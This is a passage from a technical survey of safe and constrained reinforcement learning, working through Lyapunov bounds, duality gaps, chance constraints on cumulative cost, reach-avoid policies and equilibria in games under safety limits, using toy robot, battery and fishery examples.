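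Suppose half of all runs start in a second corridor, C, from which the robot enters the same bay with probability z, at the same 5% risk. The policy with x = 1, z = 0 and y = 1/19 is safe from every state, and so is the policy with x = z = 20/29 and y = 1/10. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy with x ≈ 0.845, z ≈ 0.345 and y ≈ 0.080, whose chance of harm is 10.65% from A and 4.35% from C.

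The overall chance of harm is 7.5%, the average for the two original policies. Choosing between them by coin toss would give a 10% chance of harm for runs from A and 5% for runs from C. Averaging the visits shifts some of the harm from C to A, because an occupancy measure records how often the robot takes the shortcut but not which corridor it came from. A designer could keep separate occupancy measures for runs from A and runs from C, but both would have to give the same y, and that condition is not linear because y is a ratio of visits. If the policy could depend on where the run began, it would not need a common y, and the limits for the two corridors would be linear again.

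### Fixing a bound on future harm

The curvature comes from multiplying the chance of entering a state by the chance of later harm there. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the second factor with a number chosen in advance. Engineers call such a set of numbers, one for each state, a Lyapunov function, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who studied the stability of motion. (The convexity theorem is due to a different Lyapunov.)

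Let L(s) ≥ 0 be a proposed bound on the chance of harm from state s onwards, with L = 0 when the run has ended safely. Let h(s,a) be the immediate chance of harm, and P(s′|s,a) the chance of continuing to s′ without harm. The condition in each state is

Σ_a π(a|s) [h(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) L(s′)] ≤ L(s).

Because L is fixed, this constraint is a linear cap on the action distribution in s. The off-policy method of Chen and colleagues also obtained a linear cap by fixing later costs, but it calculated those costs from previously chosen policies, while L only has to be an upper bound.

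If the condition holds in every state, then the chance of harm from s is at most L(s) for runs of any length. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The chance of harm within zero steps is 0, which is at most L(s). If the chance of harm within n steps is at most L from every state, then the chance within n + 1 steps from s is at most the left-hand side of the condition, and so at most L(s).

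Chow and colleagues limit harm only from the starting state, so they require L to be at most δ there. Safety from every state requires L(s) ≤ δ everywhere. In both cases the permitted policies form a product of polytopes, one per state, which is a convex inner approximation of the safe set. If a safe baseline policy is known, a suitable L exists, because the baseline's own chance of harm from each state can serve as L. The baseline then meets the condition with equality, so it is always among the permitted policies.

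For the robot with a single corridor, set L(A) = 0.1. The conditions are then

y ≤ L(B) and x(0.05 + 0.95L(B)) ≤ 0.1.

Each choice of L(B) gives a box. With L(B) = 0.1, the robot can take the shortcut up to 10% of the time but enter the bay at most 20/29 of the time, or about 69%. With L(B) = 1/19, it can enter every time but take the shortcut at most 5.3% of the time. With L(B) = 0.076, it can enter up to 81.8% of the time and take the shortcut up to 7.6% of the time. All these boxes lie inside the safe set, and none contains another.

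The baseline's own harm can be a poor choice of L. If the baseline always parks in A and never takes the shortcut in B, its harm is 0 in both states and the box contains no other policy. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance in each state. Suppose the baseline is (1, 0), which has a 5% chance of harm from A. Adding the same allowance in both states until L(A) reaches 0.1 gives L(B) ≈ 0.026. About half of the spare harm goes to A, where it has no effect because the robot can already enter every time. Putting all of it in B gives L(B) = 1/19 and a box twice as high as the equal allowances give.

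They prove that if the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy, a suitable allowance makes the box contain that policy. The allowance in the proof depends on the distance between the two, which a designer usually doesn't know.

The natural remedy of using each improved policy as the next baseline can stall before it reaches the best safe policy. Suppose entering the bay earns 1, even if it does harm, and the shortcut earns 30. The expected reward from A is then x + 28.5xy. Starting from (1, 0) with the whole allowance assigned to the bay, the best policy in the box is (1, 1/19), which earns 2.5. This policy uses the full 10% from A, leaving nothing to add, so the next box has the same best policy. The robot could earn more by entering slightly less often and taking the shortcut slightly more often. The best policy that is safe from both states is (20/29, 1/10), which earns about 2.66.

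### All the boxes together

If a policy is safe from every state, its own chance of harm is a valid L that never exceeds δ. The safe set is therefore exactly the union of the boxes for all such L. As in the fine-tuning problem, this is a union of convex sets and need not be convex itself, but here it can have infinitely many pieces.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu characterise these policies in terms of slack. Let K_π(s) be the chance that policy π enters the forbidden set on its next step from s, and let Q_π(s,j) be the chance that it moves to another ordinary state j. The policy is safe from every state exactly when some numbers v(s) ≥ 0 satisfy

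δ − v(s) = K_π(s) + Σ_j Q_π(s,j)(δ − v(j)).

Here v(s) is the margin between δ and the policy's actual chance of harm from s. The result is stated for deterministic policies, but the same algebra works for randomised policies that eventually reach the target or the forbidden set. K_π and Q_π are linear in the policy, so the equation is linear when the margins are fixed. When the margins can also vary, the equation contains products of policy probabilities and margins, which produce the curved boundary in the example.

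Determining whether the set is empty is much easier. Wisniewski and Bujorianu show how to compute the lowest achievable chance of harm from every state. The method starts with any non-negative guess, finds the least harmful action in each state given the current estimates for the next states, updates the estimates, and repeats. One policy achieves the minimum from every state, so a policy that is safe from every state exists exactly when no minimum exceeds δ. This extends the earlier test, which checked the least harmful action in each state.

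They also propose a stricter requirement, called relative safety, that is easy to check. In each state, the chance of entering the forbidden set on the next step must be at most δ/(1 − δ) times the chance of reaching the target on that step. Their proof shows that this implies safety from every state, though their lemma is worded as the converse. For the robot, the target is a safe end to the run, and the rule gives x ≤ 20/29 and y ≤ 0.1. This is the same box as for L(B) = 0.1, because rearranging the rule gives the Lyapunov condition with L = δ in every state. The rule rejects (1, 1/19) because a robot that always enters the bay risks harm in A without any chance of finishing on that step.

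### Why pricing the harm works

For expected-cost constraints, the duality gap is zero even though the safe set is not convex in the policy. Reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the constrained problem is a linear program. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the excess cost keeps the objective linear. Every occupancy measure belongs to some policy, so maximising the penalised objective over policies gives the same bound as maximising it over occupancy measures. When a linear program has a finite optimum, that optimum equals the tightest such bound, even without Slater's condition.

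Suppose the 10% limit applies only from A. With the rewards above, the best policy is (0.1, 1), which enters the bay in a tenth of runs and then always takes the shortcut. It earns 0.1 × 29.5 = 2.95. With a multiplier of λ = 29.5, always parking and the reckless policy (1, 1) both have a penalised reward of 2.95, the highest of any policy. The bound is therefore 2.95 and the gap is zero.

The gap can return when the limit applies from every state. The best safe policy then earns 2.66, but the bound is still 2.95, even with separate penalties for harm from A and from B. No choice of penalties can lower it, because a coin toss that picks (1, 1) with probability 0.1 and (0, 0) otherwise earns 2.95 with a 10% chance of harm from either starting state. Averaged over the toss, the penalised reward of the two policies is therefore at least 2.95 whatever the penalties, so at least one of the policies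 must reach that value. The penalties cannot rule out this coin toss, although a robot that starts in A, tosses the coin and enters the bay is then certain to do harm.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu also prove that there is no duality gap, with one Lagrange multiplier for each state. But their theorem penalizes only the harm from the state where the run starts. It therefore treats each starting state as a separate problem, and the best policy can differ from one to another. It does not cover the search for a single policy that is safe from every starting state.

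### What a restricted policy class loses

A zero gap also depends on having every policy available. Suppose the robot can't tell the corridor from the bay and must use the same probability in both, so x = y. If the limit applies only from A, the largest safe value of x is about 0.299, which earns 2.85. Always parking and (1, 1) are still available, so the bound remains 2.95 and the gap is about 0.10. Averaging the occupancy measures of those two policies with weights 0.9 and 0.1 gives that of (0.1, 1), which this robot cannot use because x and y differ.

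Paternain and colleagues show that a rich enough class of policies, such as a sufficiently flexible network, can make the duality gap as small as desired. That makes methods based on Lagrange multipliers reasonable for large problems. Training may still miss the best policy, because reward is not concave in the network's weights and cost is not convex in them.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Fan, Zhu and colleagues, also uses the polytope, but to show that every best safe policy meets the limit exactly if all the policies that would maximise reward without the limit break it. This extends the earlier single-state result to whole runs, with occupancy measures in place of action distributions. The result also holds for the policies a network can represent if one of them is optimal among all safe policies.

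### Prices that do not settle

Most practical methods adjust the penalty on harm as they learn, raising it after the policy's chance of harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when the chance is below the limit. For the robot with a limit only from A, (1, 1) is the best policy when the penalty is just below 29.5, and parking is best when it is just above. Suppose the penalty changes by 0.1 times the difference between the policy's chance of harm and the limit. One episode with (1, 1) raises the penalty by 0.09, and each episode of parking lowers it by 0.01. The learner therefore runs (1, 1) about once in every ten episodes and parks in the others.

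On average, its chance of harm is 10% and its reward is 2.95, both exactly right. But it alternates between a policy that is certain to do harm and one that earns no reward, and never uses the safe policy (0.1, 1). A designer who keeps the last policy from training gets one of these two. Averaging the occupancy measures over all episodes gives the right policy but does not undo the harm done during training.

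Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object to guarantees that allow this. Many results limit the sum of signed violations, which is zero here because the reckless episode contributes +0.9 and the nine episodes of parking contribute −0.1 each. A stronger measure counts only the positive violations, and for this learner it grows by 0.9 every ten episodes.

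Efroni and colleagues compared both kinds of method for a learner that starts without knowing the costs or transition probabilities. Their two algorithms based on linear programming keep the sum of positive violations roughly proportional to √K over K episodes, so the average violation shrinks towards zero. For their two algorithms based on Lagrange multipliers, they could prove such a bound only for the signed sum. They thought the difference came from the optimisation methods rather than a weakness in the proofs.

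The stronger guarantee takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, a linear program over occupancy measures has a million variables, and the version that also searches over plausible transition probabilities can have up to a billion. Lagrangian methods only need to solve an unconstrained problem in each episode, one step at a time.

Müller and colleagues obtained the stronger guarantee with a price-based method by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. With a price λ and a setting η, the learner maximises the reward minus

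(1/2η) max(λ + η(harm − 0.1), 0)².

At λ = 29.5, the robot's best policy is now (0.1, 1) itself instead of a tie between two extreme policies. If λ = 29 and η = 10, the best policy enters the bay 15% of the time, which still exceeds the limit. With the ordinary penalty, the robot would enter every time. The update then adds 10 × 0.05 to λ, bringing it to exactly 29.5.

The problem in each episode is convex in the occupancy measure, but the squared term keeps it from being an ordinary reward problem. Müller and colleagues solve it as a series of ordinary reward problems. They prove that the sum of positive violations grows roughly as √K, so the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount tends to zero. Their algorithm needs a known policy that meets the limits with some margin, and it begins by running only that policy to learn about the environment. The number of these initial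 episodes can grow with the inverse square of the margin.

Fan and colleagues don't use a learned weight on the cost. Their method splits each training step into two parts. One raises the reward while leaving the cost unchanged to first order, and the other moves the cost towards the limit. With exact gradients and some regularity conditions, the cost converges to the limit. But it can approach the limit from above, so the policies used during training can be unsafe. In one simulated navigation task, the method earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the methods Fan and colleagues compared it with.

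### Meeting the limit in every episode

A total violation that grows as √K still allows unsafe episodes, especially early on. Efroni and colleagues deliberately accept this in their algorithms, which set each uncertain cost to the lowest value consistent with the data. This encourages exploration and ensures that the algorithms never rule out the best safe policy.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use cost estimates that err on the high side to decide which policies the learner may run. They prove that, with high probability, every policy it runs meets the expected-cost limits, whether these apply to the whole run or to single steps. The learner must balance several rewards, such as speed and energy use. They note that earlier work achieved zero violation for a single reward. Both methods use a known policy that meets the limits with room to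 spare.

The learner makes an initial coin toss in each episode. Suppose the limit is b, the known safe policy costs g < b, and the new candidate could cost as much as u > b according to the data so far. The learner follows the safe policy for the whole episode with probability

(u − b)/(u − g),

and otherwise follows the candidate. The expected cost is then at most b. As the data accumulate, u falls and the learner can use its candidates more often.

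In the robot example, suppose the safe policy is (1, 0), with a cost of 0.05, and the limit is 0.1. In the first episode, the algorithm assumes that the candidate policy may incur the maximum cost of 1 at each of the two steps, so it chooses the safe policy with probability (1.95 − 0.05)/1.95, or 97.4%. The first candidate picks its actions uniformly at random, so it enters the bay half the time and takes the shortcut half the time it gets there. Its actual chance of harm is about 26%. Averaged over the random choice of policy, the chance of harm is well within the limit, but if the candidate is chosen, the robot follows a policy that exceeds the limit. "Zero violation" therefore has the same weakness as driving at an obstacle 3% of the time, and an operator who can intervene after the choice may want a stricter rule.

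After T episodes, the learner averages the occupancy measures of the policies it ran and recovers a single policy from the average, so it doesn't have to pick one of them at random at the start of a run. This policy is safe with high probability because the safe occupancy measures form a convex set, and its shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Part of the bound on the shortfall is proportional to the square of the ratio between the maximum cost and the safe baseline's margin. For the robot, this factor is (2/0.05)², or 1,600, so a baseline that barely meets the limit could make learning very slow.

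If the learner knows the safe policy but not its cost, Li and colleagues can still guarantee zero violation by estimating the cost conservatively. If it knows neither, it must first search for a safe policy, and they can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long the learner continues. Their analysis also requires all randomised policies to be available. They leave deterministic policies to future work, since averaging the occupancy measures of two deterministic policies usually gives the occupancy measure of a randomised one.

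## A limit on the chance of exceeding a cost budget

Some harm builds up over a run, such as the strain that repeated overloads put on a power line. An operator may then want to limit the chance that the total exceeds a budget. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study such limits and test one on a simulated battery in the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small model of an electricity grid with 14 nodes, or buses. The battery sits at bus 14 and can charge, discharge or idle. The cost c of a step depends on how far the most heavily loaded line exceeds its rating, and an excess of 50% or more counts as 1. Later costs count for less, and the requirement is

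P(Σ_t 0.85^t c(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0.30) ≥ 0.85.

The allowed failure probability δ is therefore 0.15. An expected-cost constraint cannot express this limit. A policy that has a cost of 0.4 in 20% of runs and zero in the rest has the same average cost as one that has a cost of 0.08 in every run, but only the first ever exceeds the budget.

Lu and Yi describe the set of policies that meet a limit on the chance of exceeding a cost budget as generally non-convex. Whether the set is convex depends on the policy's memory, whether the policy may be randomised, and how the designer averages two policies.

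### Why ordinary visits are not enough

Suppose a robot must complete two rounds, each in a risky or a safe way. A risky round costs 1, a safe one costs nothing, and the budget is 1, so the robot exceeds the budget only if both rounds are risky. Let δ = 0.09.

The ordinary occupancy measure records how often each round is risky, but not how often both are risky in the same run. Consider three policies that each make each round risky half the time. If the robot tosses a separate coin for each round, it breaks the budget in 25% of runs. If it tosses one coin and makes the same choice in both rounds, it breaks the budget in 50%. If it always makes opposite choices in the two rounds, it never breaks the budget. All three policies have the same occupancy measure, so no function of that measure, linear or otherwise, can give the probability of breaking the budget.

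If the robot cannot remember the first round, its two choices are independent. Its chance of breaking the budget is then x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of a risky first and second round. With one fixed risk level x for both rounds, x² can be at most 0.09, so the highest safe level is 0.3, which gives 0.6 risky rounds on average. A robot that can vary its risk by round can choose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.09, which gives an average of 1.09. No policy, even one with memory, can do better, because a run has two risky rounds if it breaks the budget and at most one otherwise.

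Varying the risk from round to round nearly doubles the average risk but does not make the safe set convex. The pairs (1, 0.09) and (0.09, 1) are both safe, but their midpoint (0.545, 0.545) exceeds the budget 29.7% of the time. The boundary x₁x₂ = 0.09 curves the same way as the boundary for the fragile brakes.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Let b be the budget that remains. Taking action a in state s changes it to b − c(s,a). Let q_t(s,b) be the probability that the run breaks the budget, given that the robot is in state s with budget b at step t. Costs are never negative, so a broken budget stays broken and q_t(s,b) = 1 whenever b < 0. If the run ends with b ≥ 0, the value is 0. At every earlier step with b ≥ 0,

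q_t(s,b) = Σ_a π_t(a|s,b) Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) q_{t+1}(s′, b − c(s,a)).

The action determines the remaining budget and the transition determines the next state. Earlier steps don't otherwise affect whether the budget is exceeded, so a computer can fill in the whole table backwards from the last step. With discounted costs, the amount to subtract at step t is γ^t c(s,a), where γ is the discount factor (0.85 for the battery).

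Each run breaks its budget at most once, at the first step whose cost exceeds what remains. Let ρ_t(s,b,a) be the probability that at step t the robot is in state s with budget b and takes action a. Then

P(budget broken) = Σ_t Σ ρ_t(s,b,a),

where the inner sum covers the combinations with 0 ≤ b < c(s,a). This is a sum of entries of the occupancy measure for the enlarged state, so the limit defines a half-space. The flow equations are the same as before, with (s,b) in place of s. If b can take only finitely many values, the safe occupancy measures of a run of fixed length form a polytope.

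In the two-round example, the enlarged state shows whether the robot has 1 or 0 of its budget left when the second round begins. Averaging the enlarged occupancy measures of (1, 0.09) and (0.09, 1) gives a policy whose first round is risky 54.5% of the time. Its second round is always risky after a safe first round, and risky 16.5% of the time after a risky one. This policy breaks the budget in exactly 9% of runs and averages 1.09 risky rounds. State-by-state mixing of the same two policies would still give (0.545, 0.545), because neither policy's choices depend on the remaining budget.

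In this example, letting the robot see its remaining budget makes it safe to average two safe policies, but does not raise the best result. When costs are uncertain, it can do both. Suppose a risky round costs 1 only half the time. A robot that knows only which round it is in must keep its chance of breaking the budget, x₁x₂/4, at or below 0.09, so it can average at most 1.36 risky rounds. A robot that also sees its remaining budget can always take the risk in the first round. If that round costs nothing, it takes the risk again in the second, and otherwise it does so 36% of the time. It averages 1.68 risky rounds with the same 9% chance of breaking the budget.

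Convexity also requires randomised policies, because averaging deterministic policies usually gives a randomised one. In the original two-round example, the best safe deterministic policy takes a risk in one round. The main learning theorem of Lu and Yi concerns deterministic policies that can see the remaining budget, so its safe set is typically non-convex, even though the violation probability is linear in the enlarged occupancy measure.

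### Mixing two policies over a whole run

Once the budget is part of the state, exceeding it means leaving the region where b ≥ 0, so results about staying in a safe region apply. Schmid and colleagues (2023) represent each policy by a point whose coordinates are its expected cost (the quantity to minimise) and its probability of staying safe. As with mixtures of single actions, choosing at random at the start which deterministic policy to follow reaches exactly the convex hull of those policies' points. They conclude that mixing at most two deterministic policies attains any point in this hull.

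That is slightly too strong when there are finitely many policies. In the two-round example, the deterministic policies produce only three outcomes: no risky round, one risky round, or two risky rounds, which exceed the budget. Mixing all three equally gives one risky round on average and exceeds the budget a third of the time, and no mixture of only two gives both values. But the best safe point lies on the edge of the hull, where two policies are enough. For δ = 0.09, the robot takes one risky round in 91% of runs and two in the other 9%. It chooses at random once for the whole run, rather than between single actions as it did at the obstacle.

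To find the two policies, Schmid and colleagues give a reward of λ for a safe run and compute the best deterministic policy for that λ by working backwards. A higher λ never gives a less safe policy, so they can search for λ by bisection. They then mix the policies from the two ends of the last interval to meet the requirement exactly. Each bisection step halves their bound on how far the mixture is from optimal. Allowing mixtures reduces the duality gap to zero. The gap for deterministic policies alone is 0.09 in the two-round example, which is the difference between the bound of 1.09 and the one risky round that the requirement allows.

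They compared their method with an older one based on the union bound, which applies a penalty λ for every unsafe step. In a simulated fishery, the goal was to maximize the catch over 100 steps while keeping at least a 75% chance that the stock never fell below 13 units. Their policy caught 130.1 units, compared with 121.7 for the older method. One reason is that a run can fail only once, so the policy can fish whatever remains without further penalty after the stock falls below the limit. A cost budget creates the same incentive, since further costs don't affect the constraint once b is negative. To limit large overruns, an operator could add a second, larger budget with a smaller δ, which is another linear constraint if the state tracks both budgets.

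### Keeping a running total of the cost

The 2026 sequel by Schmid and colleagues counts only the cost of safe runs, so that the policy gains nothing by giving up. Whether a cost will count is unknown until the run ends, so this method also stores a running total in the state. At the end, the policy makes one extra decision, whether to count the run. Only counted runs add their cost to the objective, and the runs that are both counted and safe must make up at least the required share. Every cost and every credit for safety then arises at the last step, which turns the problem into an ordinary constrained Markov decision process.

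The extra decision can also leave out a safe run with a high objective value. Without that option, the policy could lower its objective by making such a run fail.

Schmid and colleagues tested this on the delivery robot, with its 60% success requirement, in four obstacle layouts. In the layout where the change helped most, the average cost of successful runs fell from 9.21 to 7.04. In the simplest layout, it fell only from 16.38 to 16.23. The computation used a 50 × 50 grid of positions and 225 levels of accumulated cost, or 562,500 states, and took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of λ. Reinforcement learning did not need the grid, but it took 91 to 132 minutes and gave worse results in three of the four layouts.

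Replacing continuous positions with grid cells also introduces an error in the probability of safety. Schmid and colleagues bound this error and show that a designer can compensate by requiring a higher probability of safety on the grid than the real system needs. The bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

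### Runs with no fixed end

Recovering a policy from its visits can fail when a run may last forever. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must reach a goal while keeping the chance of ever entering a forbidden state below a limit. It gives an example with a single decision, which we can picture as a robot at a junction that can wait or try to cross. For one value of the example's parameter, each attempt leaves the robot at the junction 90% of the time, takes it to its goal 9% of the time and causes a crash 1% of the time. The allowed chance of a crash is again 9%.

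A stationary policy uses the same action distribution every time the robot is in a given state. If the robot tries to cross with any positive probability, it eventually leaves the junction, with a 10% chance of leaving by crashing. The only safe stationary policy is to wait forever, so the robot never reaches the goal.

The robot does far better if it uses one biased coin toss at the start to decide whether to keep trying (with probability 0.9) or wait forever. It then crashes in 9% of runs and reaches its goal in 81%. In general, let β be the share of completed crossings that end in a crash, and let the limit be β(1 − β). A robot that keeps trying with probability 1 − β meets this limit and reaches its goal with probability (1 − β)², so its advantage over every safe stationary policy approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

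A policy is usually calculated by dividing the number of times each action is taken in a state by the number of visits to that state, but this gives the wrong policy here. The coin toss leads to nine attempts on average but infinitely many visits to the junction, because a tenth of the robots never leave it. The calculated probability of an attempt is therefore zero, and the resulting policy always waits. In a run of fixed length, with the step number included in the state, every total is finite and the division works.

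The robot doesn't need to remember the toss if it can keep track of time. Omidi and colleagues point out that there is a policy that depends only on the state and the time and has the same probabilities of reaching the goal and of crashing. Under this policy, the robot in this example tries to cross 90% of the time at first, 52% of the time after 20 steps and 4% after 50. The probability falls because the longer a robot has been at the junction, the more likely it is that the toss would have assigned it to wait.

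For larger problems, they solve a linear program for the long-run frequencies of states and actions, then build a policy that makes one random switch between two stationary policies. Here too, a monitor that rechecked the limit after the random draw would stop a robot told to keep trying, because its 10% chance of crashing exceeds the limit.

### What the enlarged state costs

With two possible costs per step, the number of possible remaining budgets can double at every step and exceed a billion after 30 steps. Lu and Yi keep the number manageable by measuring the budget in units of a fixed width, rounding the starting budget down and every cost up. They also set aside a small allowance for costs after a cut-off step. A policy that meets the limit with these adjustments therefore meets the original limit. For the battery, they use 48 steps and 197 non-negative budget levels, which turns 176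 states into about 1.7 million combinations of state, budget and step.

Rounding makes the limit much stricter when total costs often fall just within the budget. In the two-round example with units of 0.3, the budget of 1 becomes three units and the cost of a risky round becomes four. A single risky round then counts as exceeding the budget, and the highest permitted average number of risky rounds drops from 1.09 to 0.18. Units of 0.5 would leave that average at 1.09. In the battery model, the rounded test could in the worst case reject a total just above 0.223, although the real budget is 0.30. This would require an overload at nearly every step, because steps without an overload have no cost to round up.

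Planning is also hard. Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when every outcome is certain. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At each step the policy either skips an item or takes it, which adds the item's value to the reward and its weight to the cost.

This difficulty remains when policies can randomise. If the items are too heavy to take together, the best randomised policy takes all of them with probability δ and otherwise takes the best set that fits, so finding it still requires solving the knapsack problem. The safe occupancy measures form a convex set, but it can have exponentially many dimensions.

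Lu and Yi's learning theorem avoids the problem by assuming a planning oracle, a solver that always returns a policy within some gap ξ of the best one that passes their safety test. The theorem therefore counts the data a learner needs but does not limit its computing time.

### Learning when the transitions are unknown

The learner in Lu and Yi can sample next states from any state-action pair. It takes n samples for each pair and forms the set of all next-state distributions p for which the KL divergence D(p̂‖p) from the observed frequencies p̂ is small. It then runs the recursion for q with the most harmful distribution in each set. If the sets contain the true distributions, the result is an upper bound on the chance of exceeding the budget.

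These sets do not depend on the policy, so the bound holds for all policies at once, including one the learner picks after seeing the data. Testing policies separately would require a correction for the number of policies, which can be exponential. If two policies pass the test, so does a policy that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them, because the worst case of an average is never worse than the average of the worst cases.

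Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, and d₀ the largest number of possible next states after any action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Apart from a constant and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires a total of

d₀SA [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

samples. With high probability, the learner then returns a policy that meets the original chance constraint. Its total reward is within ε + ξ of the best policy whose chance of breaking the rounded budget is at most δ − ρ. The safety margin ρ thus excludes policies close to the limit from the comparison. The first term is the cost of estimating rewards, and the second is the cost of verifying safety near the limit, so halving ρ quadruples the second term. For fixed d₀, Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

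To leave room for error, the algorithm accepts only policies with a certified violation probability of at most δ − 3ρ/4. If none qualifies, it returns "unresolved". This can mean either that no safe policy exists or that there is too little data to identify one, and the output does not show which. The operator needs a separate fallback for that case.

### Results on the grid

In the battery experiment, Lu and Yi considered only 145 policies. One always idles, and the others charge or discharge when the load, the price and the stored energy meet certain conditions. A computer can check all of them, so Lu and Yi did not need an oracle. They used a margin of ρ = 0.0035 and ran 60 trials at each sample size.

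With up to 1,000 samples per state-action pair, every trial was unresolved. With 1,500 samples, 59 of the 60 trials returned a policy, and at every larger sample size all 60 did. All 599 returned policies were safe under the true model. At 5,000 samples, every trial returned the best safe candidate, which had a total reward of 4.464.

The proof requires far more samples, roughly ten billion per pair with these settings. It has to certify policies whose violation probability is within 0.0035 of the limit, whereas a test on 145 candidates can succeed with much less precision if the good ones are further below the limit.

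Lu and Yi compared their method with an expected-cost constraint that caps the average total cost at 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, which guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality. The expected-cost method could also choose randomly between candidates at the start, but it returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Even with perfect knowledge of the model, its reward would be 4.455, about 0.2% less than that of the best safe candidate. On this grid, the chance constraint therefore needed far less data but added little reward. In a small artificial problem where neither method could mix policies, the difference in reward was larger, 4.40 against 3.91 after 8 million samples per pair.

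None of the 145 battery policies depends on the remaining budget, so the experiment used the enlarged state only to check them. It does not measure how much a policy could gain by taking less risk as the budget runs down.

In the artificial problem, the best safe deterministic policy earned 4.404, while a numerical search over randomised policies found one that earned 4.510 at the same 13% limit. Lu and Yi's method for randomised policies gradually adjusts the action probabilities using simulated runs. After 168 million runs, it produced a policy that earned only 4.295. They tested this policy on 602,267 new runs and accepted it because the estimated violation probability plus a margin was 12.8%, below the limit. If a policy fails this test, the method returns "unresolved". An accepted policy is safe with high probability. For reward, the method is guaranteed only to come close, on average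 over training, to a point where no small safe change would raise the reward to first order, and such a point can be far from the best safe policy.

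## Several decision-makers under one safety limit

When several players choose policies and each one's payoff depends on the others' choices, a player usually has no policy that is best whatever the others do. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Under a safety limit, the combination must be safe, and no player can gain by a change that the limit permits.

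### Where existence proofs use convexity

A player's best responses are the permitted policies that earn the most against the other players' policies. In an equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others. Game theorists usually prove that an equilibrium exists by applying Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the rule that assigns to each combination of policies its set of best responses. The theorem applies if the permitted combinations form a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set, if the best responses to each combination form a non-empty convex set, and if a limit of best responses is always a best response to the limit of the combinations they respond to. It follows that some combination is among the best responses to itself, and that combination is an equilibrium.

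The shape of the set matters because a continuous map from a set to itself may have no fixed point if the set has a hole or a gap. Rotating a ring by 90 degrees, for example, moves every point, but every continuous map from a disc to itself has a fixed point. If the payoff is linear in the player's own policy, a convex permitted set also makes the set of best responses convex, because any average of two best responses is permitted and earns the same payoff.

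When one player's choice changes what another may do, safety limits complicate the proof that an equilibrium exists. Debreu proved existence for such games in 1952. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) explains that he assumed each player always has a permitted policy, whatever the others do. Rosen's 1965 theorem drops that assumption when all players share the same limits, but it requires the set of safe policy combinations to be convex.

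### An equilibrium that disappears

In matching pennies, one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose a patrol robot checks the north door with probability p and the south door otherwise, while a thief tries the north door with probability q. The robot earns 1 if they choose the same door and loses 1 if not, and the thief's payoff is the opposite. The robot's expected payoff is

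(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Without a safety limit, the only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2.

Now suppose one of the two corridors leading to the doors is wet, and the operator considers each equally likely to be the wet one. A patrol does harm 25% of the time in the wet corridor and never in the dry one. The operator caps the harm rate at 10% and requires the cap to hold with probability at least 1/2. The cap holds when p ≤ 0.4 if the north corridor is wet, and when p ≥ 0.6 if the south corridor is. A policy needs to meet the cap in only one of these scenarios, so it is safe if p ≤ 0.4 or p ≥ 0.6. As with the safety prompts, the safe set is a union of convex pieces.

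No equilibrium exists, because no permitted p is a best response to the thief's best response. If p is at least 0.6, the thief's only best response is always to go south (q = 0), and the robot's only best response to that is p = 0. If p is at most 0.4, the thief always goes north, and the robot's only best response is p = 1. These two cases cover every permitted p.

Kakutani's theorem does not apply here because the permitted set has a gap. Every permitted p is a best response to q = 1/2, but p = 1/2 is not permitted. The robot can guarantee an average payoff of only −0.2, by choosing p = 0.4 or p = 0.6, while the thief can hold that payoff to 0 by choosing q = 1/2. If this zero-sum game had an equilibrium, the two values would be equal.

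A game with a non-convex safe set can still have an equilibrium. If the robot could use any p up to 0.6 or from 0.8 upwards, p = q = 1/2 would still be an equilibrium. The operator can also restore an equilibrium with a convex inner approximation. If she permits only p ≤ 0.4, the robot chooses p = 0.4 and the thief always goes north. The robot's payoff is then −0.2, which it could already guarantee before. A coin toss between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 would restore the original equilibrium, but only if the operator applies the cap after the toss, because the harm rate averaged over the toss is 12.5% whichever corridor is wet.

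### Limits on each player's own policy

Whether an equilibrium exists can depend on the rule about which harm rates to tolerate. Suppose the robot's two patrols have the independent, normally distributed harm rates from the earlier two-action example. With δ = 0.05 and a cap of 0.09, p can lie anywhere between 0.22 and 0.78, so the equilibrium at 1/2 remains. With δ = 0.95 and a cap of 0.01, p must be at most 0.22 or at least 0.78, and the argument above shows there is no equilibrium.

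Madani, Lisser and Toffano (2026), in *Robust Chance-Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games*, study two-player games in which each player must satisfy random linear limits on their own strategy, each with a given probability. These limits reduce to second-order cone constraints, so each player's permitted set is convex. The minimax theorem then gives an equilibrium if the sets are also non-empty, closed and bounded. Madani and colleagues show how to find it by solving one convex problem for each player. They cover elliptical distributions and cases in which the players know only the mean and covariance, only the mean and a bound on the covariance, or only bounds on both.

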